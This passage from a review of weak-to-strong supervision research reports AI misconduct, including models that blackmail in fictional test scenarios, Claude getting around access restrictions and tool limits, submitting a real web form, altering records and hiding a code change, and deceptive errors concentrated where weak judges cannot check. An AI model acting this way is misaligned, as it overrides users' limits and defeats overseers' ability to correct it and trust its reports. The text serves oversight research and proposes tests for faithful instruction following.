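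At first the results looked excellent. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained only to judge Python programs was right on 84% of questions about US history, compared with about 97% for the best model trained on history questions. Training on easy visual puzzles also carried over fairly well to much harder ones.

The researchers then wrote requests for which the answer that sounds good differs from the one that follows the instructions. In a simplified example, the user asks for an animal that barks and tells the model not to answer in capitals, even though it would receive $100 for using them. After training on ordinary instructions, the reward model often scored the answer in capitals higher. It also scored accurate answers higher when the user had explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

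The reward model seems to have relied partly on how predictable a response was. Across the test sets, it chose the response with the higher probability under the pretrained model 70% of the time, but the response that followed the instruction only 66% of the time. Larger models did better when the task merely looked different, but on average no better on the requests designed to expose a wrong rule.

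Clymer and colleagues also tried methods that read the verdict from the model's internal activity. The best of these did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but on 6 of the 15 hardest test sets it still did about as well as guessing, or worse.

Clymer and colleagues used 2023 models and tested only whether they could judge responses, not whether they followed instructions. The result shows that a wide range of topics isn't enough, though it doesn't refute the hopeful argument. The training set also needs requests where the obedient response is unusual, such as a request for a deliberately wrong answer. People can check many of these easily, so a weak judge could supply the labels.

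### Behaving worse where the judge knows less

A model may also follow instructions well on subjects the judge understands and badly on others. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this *weak-to-strong deception*, although their experiments don't establish that the model intends to deceive.

A weak judge taught a stronger student model to pick the more harmless of two responses, while a second training signal worked against that goal. In one version, this signal rewarded the student for choosing the harmful response whenever it already leaned towards that response. In a more realistic version, the student also trained on data about helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

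The researchers then looked at the examples that a student got right without the second signal but wrong with it. Their *deception score* is the share of these new mistakes that occur on examples where the strong model knows the answer and the judge doesn't. A model counts as knowing an answer if, after training on ground truth, it gives the correct answer a probability of at least 75%.

Suppose the second signal causes 100 new mistakes, and 30 of them are on examples within the strong model's knowledge but not the weak judge's. The deception score is then 0.3. An even spread of mistakes would produce the same score if such examples make up 30% of the test set, but if they make up only 10%, the mistakes are concentrated where the judge is least able to detect them.

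In the reward model experiments, the scores were mostly around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest model was the judge. The scores rose as the gap in ability between judge and student grew. Part of this rise was expected, because a stronger student knows more that the judge doesn't. But when Yang and colleagues checked this, the score grew faster than the share of examples where the student knew something the judge didn't. They conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

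A simpler explanation is that where the judge knows little, its labels are uncertain or often wrong, so they only weakly constrain the student to the intended behaviour. A competing signal will then have the most effect there, even if the student cannot tell what the judge knows. The researchers also trained only on confident, correct labels, and this did not lower the scores. That result fits the simpler explanation too, because the student then had no labels for the examples the judge was unsure about.

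Either explanation is a problem for developers, because real training combines many aims, some much easier to judge than others. If a developer rewards lease summaries for being accurate and pleasant to read, a judge who knows nothing about leases will enforce pleasantness much better than accuracy. Passing the judge's supervision to the student through a model of intermediate size lowered the deception scores somewhat, probably because the intermediate model knew some of what the judge didn't.

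In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) instead counted how many of the strong model's mistakes it made confidently on examples where the judge was unsure. They did not set up a deliberate conflict. They trained the judge and the strong model each by either imitation of preferred responses or reinforcement learning, and tried all four combinations on two datasets about helpful and harmless replies.

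| Judge's training | Strong model's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

With the same judge, the strong model made a larger share of these mistakes after reinforcement learning in all four comparisons. The worst kind of judge differed between the datasets, so the strong model's training isn't the only cause.

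Osooli and colleagues suggest that wide variation in the strong model's confidence between examples is a warning sign. Across the eight settings, this variation had a rank correlation of 0.93 with confident mistakes where the judge was unsure. Part of that correlation follows from how they defined a confident mistake, which required the model's confidence to be above 0.75 or below 0.25. The standard deviation of confidence was about 0.12 in the setting with the least variation, so few examples there could qualify, compared with about 0.30 in the setting with the most. The researchers call the correlations exploratory because they had only eight settings and one family of models.

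Both studies support having developers divide an expert-checked sample of responses by the weak judge's confidence and report the failure rate for each part. If the model fails on 2% of the responses the judge was confident about and 20% of the others, the average will be a poor guide to how the model performs on work the judge cannot check.

### Evidence from frontier models

A habit trained in one setting may not carry over to another. Before 2025, most of Anthropic's safety training for Claude was conversations without tool use. That worked while people mainly used Claude for chat. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think gaps in this training were largely why Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved as agents.

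They measured this with fictional scenarios in which a model could achieve an assigned goal unethically, such as by blackmail. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
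| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in scenarios nearly identical to the test helped surprisingly little unless the examples also explained the behaviour. The advice conversations were the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on them still worked as well as 28 times as much training on similar scenarios, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader automated assessment.

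The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. More varied training requests also helped, even when the only change was to add varied instructions and tools the model didn't need.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and it hardly ever chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than later models. When a developer trains a model on one kind of situation, a good score there is little evidence of how the model will behave in others. To test that, the developer has to keep whole kinds of situation out of training, not just individual examples.

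These experiments tested ethical conduct rather than instruction following, and they didn't use a weak judge. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to game rewards when the training encourages it, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. In one scenario, just giving the AI a name other than Claude made Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave more often.

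Real use has produced failures closer to instruction following. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around access restrictions or limits in its own tools, or submitted a form on a real website when it shouldn't have. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged that the actions had minimal real-world impact, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

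The published cases don't show how often this happens, because that would require knowing how many times Claude met a restriction and stopped. They do show that a model can pursue its assigned task while ignoring limits the user would have wanted it to respect. This also happened in some more serious cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. The models kept to their assigned exercises, although in some cases they tried to stop the task. One model still took harmful actions after researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the situation was real.

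In a different kind of failure, the model acts against the user's instructions for a reason of its own. Anthropic's case studies include models that altered records or hid a code change. A judge who sees only the finished work could miss either kind of failure, and would probably reward an agent that got around a restriction, because the task is complete.

A developer can test whether an agent follows instructions faithfully without judging the quality of difficult work. The developer gives the agent a task that it can't complete within its restrictions, so the faithful response is to stop and explain why. The developer can then check a log of the agent's actions to see whether it did. Some tasks can state the restriction and others can leave it implied. The developer can also ask for a confession afterwards to see whether the agent reports what it did. Each test should run in a closed environment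 so that a failure doesn't affect real websites.

### How the experiments differ from the real problem

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments may be easier than supervising a model that surpasses people. Both apply to most research that uses a small model as the judge.

**Human mistakes may be easier to copy.** A strong language model has had far more training in predicting people than predicting small models, so a student that learns to correct a small model's mistakes might still copy a person's.

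Using people as judges is the direct way to test this. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models and checking whether the results look similar. Sandwiching does much the same with adults who lack expertise. A useful comparison would be to train two copies of a strong model on the same examples, one with labels from people and one with labels from a small model that is equally accurate. If the first copy repeats more of its judge's mistakes, existing results are too optimistic.

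**Pretraining data already contains human-level judgements.** The internet is full of science questions with answers, reviews with ratings and arguments about whether somebody did what they were asked. A student may only need a hint to reproduce judgements that people have written down. Nobody has written down correct judgements of work that is too advanced for any human to judge, so a future model would have to develop the knowledge to judge such work in some other way, and that knowledge may be harder to bring out.

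Image models offer a partial test because some are pretrained on pictures without labels. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise such models, and the students did much better than their judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports similar experiments with other small classifiers as judges. Plain training gave a PGR of 0.14 to 0.27, and a method that combines several judges gave 0.19 to 0.31. A student can therefore surpass its judge without human labels in pretraining. However, recognising objects in pictures is very different from deciding whether a program does what its user wanted.

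For language models, Clymer and colleagues suggest using tasks that the models already do better than people, such as predicting the next word of a text. The correct answer is the word that actually comes next in the text.

An experiment can reduce one of these differences without reducing the other. Human judges make human mistakes, but the work they judge is usually of a kind that people have already discussed online. Pretraining for the image models included no labels, but it also gave them no practice at predicting people.

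Chess could address both. Researchers could take a language model that has learned through practice games to play better than any person, and tell it to play for a draw. Amateur players would judge whether its moves served that aim, and the model would be trained on their judgments. The researchers would then use a chess engine, kept out of the training, to check whether the model was playing for a draw or only making moves that looked that way to an amateur.
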